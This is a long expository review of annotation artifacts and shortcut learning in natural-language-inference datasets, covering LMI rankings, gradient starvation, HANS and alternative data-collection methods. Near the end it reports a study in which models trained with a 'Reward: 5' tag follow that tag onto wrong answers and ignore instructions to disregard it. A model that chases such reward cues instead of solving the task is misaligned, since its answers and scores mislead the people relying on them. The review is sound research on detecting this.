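Training reduces a model's average error over all the examples, so a rule helps more if it applies more often. In the invented dataset, guessing at random would be right for about 3,333 of the 10,000 occurrences of "not". Always answering "contradiction" would be right for 6,000, a gain of 2,667. The same rule is always right for "nobody", but it gains only 133 correct answers because the word is rarer.

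Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. Imagine a model that at first gives each label its overall probability p(y), then learns to give it p(y | w) whenever it meets w. Its average loss per word occurrence falls by the sum of the word's LMI scores over all labels:

reduction in loss = Σ_y p(w, y) × log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

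If the other 4,000 occurrences of "not" are split evenly between entailment and neutral, each of those labels contributes about −0.0010, because "not" appears with them less often than expected. The total reduction is 0.0015, compared with 0.0002 for "nobody". LMI is therefore a better guide than PMI to how much a model gains by learning about a word.

LMI is an imperfect guide because the ranking for one label ignores the negative terms for the others. For example, a word with 100,000 occurrences, 40% in contradictions and 30% under each of the other labels, would have an LMI for contradiction of 0.0073. This is twice that of "not", but learning about the word would reduce the loss by only 0.0010. LMI rankings therefore favour very common words more than training does. The calculation also treats each word separately, whereas a model processes whole sentences, in which several words may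 provide the same information.

### The head and the tail

Du and colleagues calculated the LMI between each word and each label, then ranked the words for each label by their scores. The scores fall quickly from a high-scoring head to a long tail of low-scoring words. The head consists mostly of negations, numbers, punctuation and function words such as "the" and "is". The tail contains rarer words that carry more of a sentence's meaning.

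They attribute this to the many topics that MultiNLI and FEVER cover. The words that matter most in one example, such as the name of a river or a legal term, rarely occur in others, so they cannot have a high LMI. A word like "only" can occur with any topic, and workers used it as a kind of negation in both datasets, as in the false claim "Down With Love is only a book" in FEVER and the contradiction "Only the Hellenistic period" in MultiNLI.

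A word can belong to the head and still be necessary, as Joshi and colleagues argued about "not". Du and colleagues say that head words carry little information for the task, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. The premise mentions "increasing national saving to 19", and the hypothesis is "National savings are 18 now". They treat the number 18 as a shortcut, yet a reader who could not see it could not tell that the two sentences disagree.

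The features in the head also depend on the dataset. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) lists the SNLI words with the highest z-scores after removing function words. "Sleeping" leads the list for contradiction, "outdoors" leads the list for entailment, and "parents" and "tired" lead the list for neutral. The z-score rises with frequency, so these words should also have a high LMI. Most of them are ordinary content words, which can reach the head because SNLI's sentences all describe photographs and the same activities and places recur.

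No phrase in MultiNLI is as strongly tied to one label as the strongest phrases in SNLI. According to *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019), MultiNLI's most informative two-word phrase, "and never", favours contradiction by only 8 to 1, while SNLI's "nobody is" almost always occurs with contradiction. Both datasets have fewer phrases that point to entailment, probably because workers could write an entailment by leaving words out of the premise.

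Du and colleagues define the head as the 5% of words with the highest LMI for a label. They chose this cut-off because they found it captured most of the shortcut words, but they do not report results for other cut-offs. The definition is broad, since SNLI has about 28,000 different words and its head would therefore contain 1,400 for each label. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Under this law, the 1,400 most common words would account for about 72% of all word occurrences in SNLI.

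Most of these common words would be in the head for at least one label. A word's shares under the three labels add up to 100%, so unless it is balanced, it occurs more often than expected under at least one label. For a very common word, even a slight excess gives a higher LMI than a rare word can reach. A word picked at random from a hypothesis is therefore quite likely to be in some label's head, whether or not it is an artifact.

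### Skewed features and skewed classes

Researchers more often apply "long-tailed" to labels than to words, meaning that some labels in a dataset have far fewer examples than others. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort the C classes of an image dataset from the most examples (n₁) to the fewest (n_C), and call the dataset long-tailed if n₁ is much larger than n_C.

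A dataset can have unequal label frequencies without a strong association between words and labels, or the reverse. SNLI's labels are almost equally common, but its wording often reveals the label. The labels in *FEVEROUS* (2021), a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia's text and tables, are quite unequal in frequency. Its builders monitored the association between words and labels during annotation and found no strong one. The table compares a classifier's accuracy without the premise or evidence to the share of the most common label.

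| Dataset | Share of the most common label | Accuracy from the hypothesis or claim alone |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| FEVER (development set) | 33.3% | 61.7% |
| FEVEROUS | 56% | 58% |
| AmbiFC | 60.5% | 62.2% |

Balancing the classes in a dataset does not necessarily balance its features. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (2022) shows this for MSCOCO-Attribute, a dataset of photographs labeled with objects' properties. Even when each class has the same number of photographs, a few properties are common and most are rare.

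Scraped data is often skewed both within classes and between them. Liu, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Dataset Construction (ADC)*, point out that an image search for "wool suit" returns mostly black, grey and navy suits, and very few pink ones. If the search also finds more suits than shawls, the classes are unequal in size. For their own clothing dataset, they searched for every combination of ten colours, ten materials and ten patterns for each type of garment, and kept at most 100 images per search. This left about 90 images for each combination, though people who checked a sample found at least 22% of the labels wrong.

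Keyword searches can have the same result. Suppose a search returns 100 abusive tweets and 900 harmless ones, and 60 of the abusive tweets and 40 of the harmless ones mention football. A developer might correct the class imbalance by using each abusive tweet nine times. Each class then has 900 tweets, but 540 of the 580 tweets that mention football are abusive, compared with 60 of 100 before. Football is still 13.5 times as common in abusive tweets as in harmless ones.

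A shortage of examples can also skew features. If 100 background details, such as water or a fence, each appear independently in half of all photographs, about three of them will appear by chance in every photograph of a class that has only five, while none will appear in every photograph of a class that has 500. Wan and colleagues give the example of speedboats, whose few photographs may all show the ocean.

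They tested the idea by training one network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with equally many images in each class, and another on a version with unequal class sizes. The two networks mostly relied on the same parts of each picture for common classes, but much less so for rare ones. This fits the explanation, although a network trained on few images of a class may rely on the wrong parts of a picture because it has learned little about that class.

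### Do artifacts cause the skew?

Word frequencies are long-tailed in any text, so a long-tailed ranking does not by itself show that artifacts are present. Artifacts can affect which frequent words rank highest for each label. To measure their effect, a researcher needs to know what the ranking would look like without them.

Du and colleagues attribute the skew mainly to annotation, but their evidence is indirect. On FEVER, BERT was right 67.2% of the time when given only the claim, which annotators had written, and 28.6% of the time when given only the evidence, which came from Wikipedia. The claims alone therefore reveal more about the label than the evidence alone, but these results don't show how much of that information is in the head of the distribution, or that claims from other sources would have a flatter distribution.

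SNLI's premises are a useful control because each one occurs almost equally often with all three labels. Word frequencies in the premises are as uneven as in other English text, but every premise word should have an LMI close to zero. Uneven word frequencies therefore do not produce high LMI unless the frequency of a word also differs between labels.

#### Shuffled labels

Hypotheses lack this built-in balance, but a researcher could remove the associations by shuffling the labels. The text stays the same, each hypothesis gets a label at random, and a program recalculates the LMI of every word. Repeating this many times shows what scores to expect from frequency and chance alone. In the invented dataset of a million word occurrences, if occurrences are independent, the typical size of a chance score for a word that occurs n times is:

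√(n × 1/3 × 2/3) / 1,000,000

For "not", this is roughly 0.00005, about 1/75 of its actual score. For a word that occurs 100,000 times, it is 0.00015, not far below the score of "nobody", which occurs only in contradictions. Shuffled data would therefore also rank common words at the top, but "not" would have a far lower score.

As with the z-test, assuming independence leads us to underestimate how often large scores arise by chance. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) examines the similar problem of finding words that are more common in one collection of texts than in another. The usual score, the log-likelihood ratio, is a sum of terms that each equal an LMI multiplied by twice the number of word occurrences. The standard test treats every occurrence as an independent draw, but a text about fishing may use "boat" ten times and most other texts not at all, which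 makes large chance scores much more likely than the test assumes.

Mildenberger solves this by shuffling whole texts rather than single words. The equivalent in SNLI would be to shuffle whole hypotheses and keep all copies of a reused sentence together. Nobody appears to have published a shuffled version of Du and colleagues' ranking.

#### New examples from the same source

Another way to recognise accidental associations is to check whether the same words recur in new data. *Fool Me Twice* (2021) compares FEVER with a dataset from an online game in which players wrote true and false claims to fool each other. Seven phrases, including "did not", "is only" and "incapable of", were among the top ten for refuted claims in both FEVER's training and development sets. The game's two lists had no phrase in common.

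The game's lists still had a few high-scoring phrases at the top. In its development set, "by a" had an LMI of 0.0056, compared with 0.0053 for "did not" in FEVER's. "Innocent iii" also ranked highly, presumably because a few false claims were about that pope. Such coincidences are more likely in the game's dataset because it is much smaller than FEVER, but they show that a high LMI is not enough to identify an artifact.

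These claims were also written to fit a label, since the players knew whether they were writing a true or a false one. A classifier given only the claims scored 61.9%, compared with 79.1% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims. Evidently, claims can be written to fit a label without producing artifacts as strong as FEVER's.

#### Text that nobody wrote to order

The LMI ranking for AmbiFC, whose claims come from real search questions, also has a head, but the phrases in it reveal little about the label. Thorne and colleagues found that four phrases, "the same", "is the", "is a" and "there is", account for about a quarter of the original questions. Their LMI is high because they are so common. Phrases that reveal more about the label, such as "has never" and "is possible", occur in less than 2% of the questions.

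Park, Min and colleagues (2021) made a more direct comparison in *FaVIQ*. Their dataset contains 188,000 claims that a program made from real search questions and their answers. They plotted the LMI of the 100 highest-scoring two-word phrases and found much lower scores in FaVIQ than in FEVER. The top phrases for refuted claims included "is only" and "incapable of" in FEVER, and "of the" and "on september" in FaVIQ.

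However, the way Park and colleagues built their false claims could explain much of the difference. For part of FaVIQ, they used ambiguous questions, such as when a film was made, which could refer to filming in 2000 or release in 2001. They created true claims by matching each event with its year, and false ones by swapping the years. Each event and each year therefore appears in one true and one false claim, so most words are balanced between the two. FaVIQ also scored lower than AmbiFC, even though both datasets started from real questions, so the origin of the text cannot fully explain the difference.

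*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) comes closer to isolating the effect of writing. It compares hypotheses that workers wrote with existing sentences that a program paired, using about 3,000 training examples of each. Because the sets are the same size, chance should affect their scores to a similar degree. The written hypotheses had associations like MultiNLI's, including many negations among the contradictions, while the paired sentences had weaker ones. This agrees with Poliak and colleagues' comparison of SNLI and MPE. But the paired sentences also shared many words with each other, which may have contributed to the result. The comparison also used PMI, so it does not show how the LMI ranking would change.

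#### A planted artifact

Du and colleagues also created an artifact deliberately. They chose a type of double quotation mark that was rare in MultiNLI and added it to the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples. Its LMI with entailment became much higher than that of any existing shortcut word. A habit that affects only a tenth of one label's examples can thus put a previously rare feature at the top of the ranking. Real habits are less consistent, since workers also use words like "not" under other labels. The experiment also cannot measure how much of the existing head such habits produced.

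## Why neural networks learn the artifacts first

A feature's LMI roughly measures how much a model could reduce its loss by learning that feature. Whether the model learns it first, and whether it then learns anything harder, depends on how training works and how easily the model can detect the feature.

### How training favours a frequent feature

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training procedure computes the gradient, which describes how a small change to each parameter would change the loss. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

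The role of frequency is easiest to see in a much simpler classifier, which has one weight per word and decides whether a hypothesis is a contradiction. It adds up the weights of the words in the hypothesis to get a score s, and gives contradiction the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−s). With log loss, each step changes a word's weight in proportion to this sum over all examples that contain the word:

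Σ (y − p)

Here y is 1 for a contradiction and 0 for anything else. If the classifier is already confident and right about an example, p is close to y and the example contributes almost nothing.

Suppose "not" occurs in 1,000 examples, of which 900 are contradictions and 100 are exceptions. Two rarer words each occur in ten of these examples, one only in contradictions and the other only in exceptions. All weights start at zero, so p starts at 0.5.

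| | Change to "not" | Change to the rare word in contradictions | Change to the rare word in exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | +400 | +5 | −5 |
| Once "not" alone gives p = 0.9 | 0 | +1 | −9 |

At first, the weight for "not" changes 80 times as fast as the weights for the two rare words. Once the classifier has learned "not", it learns the first rare word only a fifth as fast as before, because it already gets those contradictions mostly right. But it learns the second rare word faster, because it is now confidently wrong about the exceptions. How much a model learns beyond an artifact therefore depends a lot on the exceptions, which don't exist when the artifact is always right.

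*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. In one experiment, the researchers brightened every dog photograph in a dataset and darkened every cat photograph. A network trained on these pictures classified new pictures perfectly if they had been brightened or darkened in the same way, but failed on ordinary photographs. Whiskers and body shapes were still visible in the training pictures, but brightness alone was enough to distinguish the dogs from the cats.

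*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates how much a few exceptions can matter. A small network had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both horizontal and vertical position. After a small shift removed the overlap, it used only horizontal position, which was now enough to bring the loss close to zero.

### How easily a network can extract a feature

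Frequency and reliability are properties of the data, but some features are also easier for networks to detect than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They built artificial datasets in which every example had two features. The "core" feature indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" feature usually did so less often. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its strength in the input. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would:

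shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − optimal reliance

Networks relied too much on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature. When the shortcut was available enough, they even preferred it to the more reliable core feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, but it appeared in networks with just one nonlinear hidden layer and grew with depth. Hermann and colleagues also tested ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less reliable.

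The word-counting classifier above is linear, so it explains why a frequent feature is learned first but probably not why a deep network continues to rely on it too much. Applying the idea of availability to text is also an inference, because these experiments used artificial data and images. The inference seems reasonable, since a network needs only one word to detect "not" but has to compare two whole sentences to judge whether one follows from the other.

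### Which words a trained model uses

Du and colleagues tried to find out whether BERT relies on the head of the LMI distribution, the 5% of words with the highest LMI for a label. They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. It starts from a blank input x₀, moves to the real input x in small steps (50 in this case), and measures at each step how sensitive the output f is to each part of the input:

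attribution = (x − x₀) × average of ∂f/∂x over the steps

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, so Du and colleagues combined the attributions for those numbers into one score per word. They then counted the training examples in which the highest-scoring words belonged to the head:

| Words considered | MultiNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| The highest-scoring word | 25.3% | 10.8% |
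| Either of the top two | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| Any of the top three | 66.0% | 31.4% |

They conclude that the models rely too heavily on the head. But the main text gives no chance rate, and 25.3% may be no better than chance. Under Zipf's law, the most common 5% of words make up about 72% of SNLI's text, and probably a similar share of MultiNLI's. If a word counts when it is in the head for any label, a word picked at random would count about 70% of the time.

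If the word must be in the head for the example's own label, the chance rate is lower. At least a third of a common word's occurrences are under a label it is associated with, so the chance rate is at least 24%, about the same as the reported figure.

The other rows give a further reason to doubt that BERT favours head words. If it did, the top word should be in the head more often than the second-highest. But on MultiNLI, the second-highest word must have been in the head in at least 26.0% of examples (51.3 minus 25.3), more often than the top word, and the same is true for FEVER. Scoring randomly chosen words from the same examples would show whether BERT has any preference for head words.

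Du and colleagues have stronger evidence that the models concentrate on the text workers wrote. In MultiNLI, the highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis in 75.8% of entailments, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral examples. In FEVER, it was in the claim at least 83.8% of the time for every label. Chance cannot explain these figures, because hypotheses are usually shorter than premises, and in SNLI they contain about 37% of the words.

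However, the researchers applied integrated gradients only to the layers they had added on top of BERT. By that point, BERT has mixed information from both sentences into each word's vector. A high score for a word in the hypothesis may therefore partly reflect the premise.

### What models learn early

Du and colleagues also tested whether models learn from shortcut examples first. They split MultiNLI's training set into a shortcut half and a hard half, then trained BERT on one half after the other, measuring its accuracy ten times during training. When the shortcut half came first, validation accuracy rose quickly, then fell once training moved on to the hard half.

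This fits the theory, but the test is partly circular. The researchers decided which examples were shortcuts by checking whether the model gave the same answer and similar word attribution scores after its first pass through the data as at the end of training. Examples the model learned early were therefore more likely to be in the shortcut half. The hard half may also contain more ambiguous or mislabelled examples, which would lower accuracy for other reasons. And because the researchers did not adjust BERT itself during the first pass, the curves only show how the added layers learned.

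Some independent evidence comes from a survey by Du and colleagues, which cites reading-comprehension models that picked up a shortcut in the first few training steps. The survey also cites work in which longer training greatly improved results on out-of-distribution tests, so models that learn artifacts first can evidently learn other things later.

### A planted quotation mark

Du and colleagues got their clearest result by adding an unusual quotation mark to 10% of MultiNLI's entailment examples and training DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on this data. When they then added the mark to every hypothesis in a test set, the model labelled every example as entailment, so it got all the contradictions and neutral examples wrong.

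They conclude from this that the model relies exclusively on simple features and ignores complex ones. But the same model scored 82.0% on ordinary MultiNLI examples without the mark, compared with 82.4% for a model that had never seen it. It had learned about as much from the rest of the data as the other model, but when the mark was present, it followed the mark instead.

The experiment shows that a feature found in only about 3% of the training data can determine a model's answer. Real artifacts are usually less consistently matched to a label, so using the rest of the sentence can still improve the model's predictions during training.

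### Easy and hard test examples

Gururangan and colleagues looked for reliance on real artifacts by dividing each test set in two. They called an example easy if fastText could label it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard if it could not. They then tested three of the best models of the time, which had been trained on both sentences:

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI (matched), all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
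|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

All three models did much worse on the hard examples, and Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts. FastText gets every hard example wrong by definition, so a model that used only the same clues would score close to 0% on them. But DIIN got 72.7% of SNLI's hard examples right, so it had learned a great deal more than those clues.

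Artifacts explain only part of the gap between easy and hard examples. Replacing "dog" with "animal" leaves a typical clue to entailment, but a model that reads both sentences can also infer the entailment easily. BERT, which came out soon afterwards, had a smaller gap. In tests by Du and colleagues, it scored 84.2% on MultiNLI overall and 75.4% on the hard examples.

The single-word probe by Gardner and colleagues is more direct evidence that models learn such clues, but it doesn't show how models use them in full sentences.

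### Word overlap

An artifact can also involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assume a premise entails any hypothesis that repeats its words. They described three versions of this rule and counted the MultiNLI training examples that agreed and disagreed with each:

| The premise is assumed to entail | Example where this is wrong | Agree | Disagree |
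|---|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Any unbroken sequence of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

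(The first row includes the examples in the second, which include those in the third.)

HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, tests for these rules. The rules give the right answer for only half of the pairs. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, answered "entailment" almost every time. They were nearly always right on that half, but mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where guessing would score 50%. BERT answered "entailment" for every pair in which the subject and object had changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

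BERT was probably able to tell these sentences apart. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. But little in MultiNLI required this ability. Of the 261 examples that contradict the first rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second simple rule about negation.

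Availability seems to matter here too. SPINN, a network that received a grammatical analysis of each sentence, did better on the second and third rules than two networks that did not, although all three had the same training data.

Frequency explains this case less well. Pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise make up 0.6% of MultiNLI's training set. The models may have learned the rule mainly from the many pairs with partial overlap, which these counts exclude.

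### What partial-input tests miss

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect word overlap, because it never sees the premise. Feng and colleagues constructed an extreme case of such a pattern, in which neither sentence reveals anything alone. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and each combination of the two stood for a label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
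|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with every label, so it can't predict the label by itself. A model that sees both sentences can get every answer right without understanding either. In the real SNLI, adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis solved a net 15% of the examples that a hypothesis-only model had got wrong.

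A high partial-input score can mislead in the opposite direction, as Srikanth and Rudinger showed by editing SNLI premises. They also edited 300 examples of a related task, in which a model decides whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa got about 75% of these right, compared with 50% for guessing. A word-counting classifier, also given both sentences, got only 24% of them right, and 16% of the edited SNLI examples. The researchers had chosen many of the examples because this classifier got the original versions right, which partly explains its low scores.

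Elazar and colleagues found that models trained on MultiNLI often kept their answer when the premise was replaced with an unrelated one. Models trained on RTE, which has weaker artifacts, changed their answer at least 97% of the time. This suggests that artifacts in the training data make models rely less on the premise, although RTE also differs from MultiNLI in other ways. A model that relied entirely on word overlap would also pass this test easily, because unrelated sentences share few words.

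### The effect of model size

Du and colleagues conclude in their survey that larger models rely less on shortcuts, citing comparisons in which the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better on out-of-distribution tests. Pretraining, the general training a model receives before it learns a particular task, also matters. The smaller version of RoBERTa beat the equivalent version of BERT on HANS by about 20 points.

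Larger models did not consistently do better in experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who compared the smaller and larger versions of six models trained on MultiNLI. In five of the six cases, the larger version was 4 to 10 points less likely to change its answer when given an unrelated premise. The exception was a version of T5, whose rate of changed answers improved from 47% to 79%.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested language models that were prompted with instructions rather than specially trained. Larger versions of LLaMA2-Chat (2023) relied more on shortcuts when they answered directly, but the largest version did best on most tests when prompted to reason step by step. These results do not support a general rule that size reduces or increases reliance on artifacts. A larger model can extract more features of every kind, and which ones it uses seems to depend on its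 training and on how it has to answer.

### Recent large language models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models by deleting all the nouns from both sentences. This usually makes it hard for a person to judge the relation between them, but leaves clues such as "not" and "never". They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

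R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had tried to fool existing models. Size made little difference, as OLMo 3 kept 68% on MultiNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, but the researchers tested it on only 400 examples from each dataset.

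The models might have memorised MultiNLI during pretraining. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other language models write new hypotheses for sentences published after September 1, 2026. Some hypotheses followed MultiNLI's instructions, and the rest avoided its best-known clues. Volunteers checked the labels, which left 168 examples in the first style and 148 in the second.

| What the models saw | Measure | MultiNLI style | Known clues avoided |
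|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sentences | Accuracy | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Everything except nouns | Advantage kept | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | Advantage kept | 42–59% | 62–74% |

With nouns removed, all eight models did better on the MultiNLI-style examples than on the other set. With only nouns and verbs kept, which removes words like "not", all seven models tested this way did better on the other set. This is good evidence that current models can use the same kinds of clues as older ones, though the two sets also differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length.

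These results are weaker evidence about how the models treat complete sentences. The models labelled at least 93% of the examples correctly when the known clues were missing, so they do not need those clues. When half the sentence is gone, it is sensible to guess from the remaining words. Gradient starvation on MultiNLI cannot directly explain the results, because the researchers did not train these models on the task. The models may have learned the associations from other inference data, or from ordinary text in which "not" often signals disagreement.

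Further training on a dataset with artifacts still causes problems. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small models from 2024, on part of MultiNLI. Both then scored 92% to 93% on MultiNLI. On the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, they scored 39.2% and 45.1%, which is better than the 2019 models scored but still worse than guessing. Gao and colleagues do not report the models' HANS scores before this training, so the result does not show how much of the problem came from MultiNLI.

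In an experiment much like the one with the planted quotation mark, Jia and Wu (*Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, 2026) trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the tag "Reward: 5" always marked the right option. When they moved the tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. A tag with the nonsense word "Florp" worked just as well. Telling two of the models to ignore the tag made almost no difference.

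Without any tag, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The tag's reliability during training had a large effect. On a set of science questions, a model followed a misleading tag in 95% of cases if the tag had always been right in training, but in only 5% if it had been right half the time. This is consistent with the idea that exceptions push a model to learn more than the shortcut.

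On mathematics problems, the tag also seemed to keep models from learning to solve the problems themselves. Without the tag, models trained with one that was always right solved only 32% to 41% of the problems, while those trained with one that was right half the time solved 81% to 87%. Gradient starvation could explain this, since a model gains little from working out the answer when the tag is always right. But the same training did much less damage on the other two sets of questions, and Jia and Wu could not determine why, because the tasks also differed in their training settings and the form of the tag.

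## Collecting the data differently

Networks learn any frequent, easily detected cues in their training data, so dataset builders have tried to collect data with fewer of them. Some changed what workers see on the screen or gave them existing sentences to label. Others asked workers to fool a model, or had a language model write the examples. Most of these methods weaken the best-known artifacts, but they do not reliably produce better training data, and several introduce new artifacts.

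### Five ways to ask for a hypothesis

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) compared five writing procedures in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*. Nineteen professional annotators in the United States wrote 8,500 training examples per procedure, with about ten annotators working on each. The premises came from Wikipedia.

The baseline followed MultiNLI, with three empty boxes to fill for each premise. Each alternative changed one thing:

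- Paragraph: the premise was a whole paragraph instead of a sentence.
- Edit premise: the three boxes already contained copies of the premise, and the annotator changed each copy to suit its label.
- Edit other: the boxes contained a different Wikipedia sentence that resembled the premise.
- Contrast: the annotator saw the premise next to a similar sentence, then wrote one hypothesis that was true only of the premise and one that was false only of the premise. This procedure produced no neutral examples.

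Bowman and colleagues hoped that longer premises and the contrast task would lead to more varied hypotheses, and that pre-filled boxes would save typing. Annotators took three to four minutes per premise under every procedure, so the pre-filled boxes did not save time.

All four alternatives weakened the links between words and labels. In the baseline data, "never" occurred 255 times, 231 of them in contradictions. In the edited-premise data, the word most strongly tied to a label was "years", and only 135 of its 239 occurrences were in neutral hypotheses. Negation words largely stopped predicting contradiction, probably because any word an annotator leaves unchanged in all three copies occurs once with each label.

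The table shows the accuracy of a RoBERTa classifier given only the hypotheses. The last two columns show how useful each dataset was for learning other tasks. The researchers trained a model on the dataset, trained it further on each of the eight language tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark, and averaged the scores.

| Procedure | Hypothesis-only accuracy | SuperGLUE, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
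| Baseline | 57.9% | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Edit other | 45.1% | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Edit premise | 40.4% | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Contrast | 56.9% (two labels) | 69.2 | 66.3 |
| No inference data | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |

The contrast result is not comparable with the others because it uses two labels instead of three, so guessing would score 50% rather than about 33%. The classifier scored 62.4% on a two-label sample of MultiNLI with the same number of examples. The validation sets had as few as 300 examples, which makes each accuracy uncertain by about three points, but the drop from 57.9% to 40.4% is far too large to be chance.

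Every dataset improved results on the other tasks, and the baseline improved them most for both models. The order of collection should, if anything, have favoured the alternatives, because many annotators started the later procedures after receiving feedback on earlier ones. About half of the baseline's lead with RoBERTa comes from one task, WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to. With XLNet, the three alternatives that use three labels were within a point of the baseline. The results are therefore moderate evidence that the alternatives are worse, with no sign that they are better.

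Models trained on the alternative data also did worse on a set of inference examples written by experts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a RoBERTa model trained on the baseline data scored 40.5, and models trained on the paragraph and editing data scored 31.7 to 35.5.

### Labelling sentences that a program paired

*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* describes a more radical change, in which workers on Mechanical Turk labelled sentence pairs but wrote nothing. One program searched news text or Wikipedia for pairs of similar sentences. Another took pairs of Wikipedia sentences with roughly the same content in two languages and translated the foreign one into English.

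Labelling is quicker than writing, so the researchers compared the methods at equal cost. They paid $0.30 to $0.40 for a written hypothesis and $0.15 to $0.175 for a label. A budget of $1,791 bought about 3,000 written examples based on news, or more than twice as many labelled pairs.

The paired sentences had weaker links between single words and labels, but the word overlap between the two sentences differed more by label. Overlap is the share of a pair's distinct words that occur in both sentences. In the news pairs found by similarity search, it averaged 46.6% for entailments and 21.8% for contradictions, compared with 23.5% and 18.4% in the written news examples. The paired data therefore gives a model stronger evidence for the word-overlap rule that misleads models on HANS.

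RoBERTa models trained on the written news examples averaged 56.6% over nine inference tests, compared with 52.8% for the paired news sentences. With Wikipedia text, writing (53.6%) and similarity search (53.8%) scored about the same, while translation scored 48.7%. The researchers also tested whether each dataset helped with five SuperGLUE tasks. With RoBERTa, the written examples changed the average score by +0.3 and −0.5 points, and the paired ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.3 points. More than half of the largest loss again came from WSC. With BERT, the choice of method made little difference, and every dataset raised the average by 0.5 to 0.9 points.

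Both experiments show that a lower hypothesis-only score does not make a dataset more useful for training. A change that removes artifacts can also make the labels less consistent, the sentences less varied, or another pattern stronger. Bowman and colleagues conclude that open-ended writing encourages creativity that helps in training, and that the resulting artifacts are "a tolerable side-effect".

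That conclusion is broader than the experiments support. SuperGLUE measures whether training a model on inference data first helps it on other tasks, after it has also trained on each task's own examples. Neither study used a test such as HANS to measure whether models trained on the new data relied less on shortcuts. The datasets were also small, and all the models date from 2019 or earlier. In a test set, a low hypothesis-only score is valuable in itself, because it means a model can't score well using the hypothesis alone. Bowman and colleagues accept that their alternatives may be useful for building test sets.

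### Writing to fool a model

In adversarial collection, workers try to write examples that an existing model gets wrong. A worker who relies on "nobody" for contradictions will rarely succeed, because a model trained on SNLI already predicts contradiction from that word, so the method should push workers towards less obvious sentences. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method to build the ANLI dataset.

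A worker on Mechanical Turk received a short passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis that fit the label for that passage. A model immediately labelled the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model chose the assigned label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Two other people then checked each hypothesis the model mislabelled, and a third settled any disagreements. Workers earned a bonus for each hypothesis that passed.

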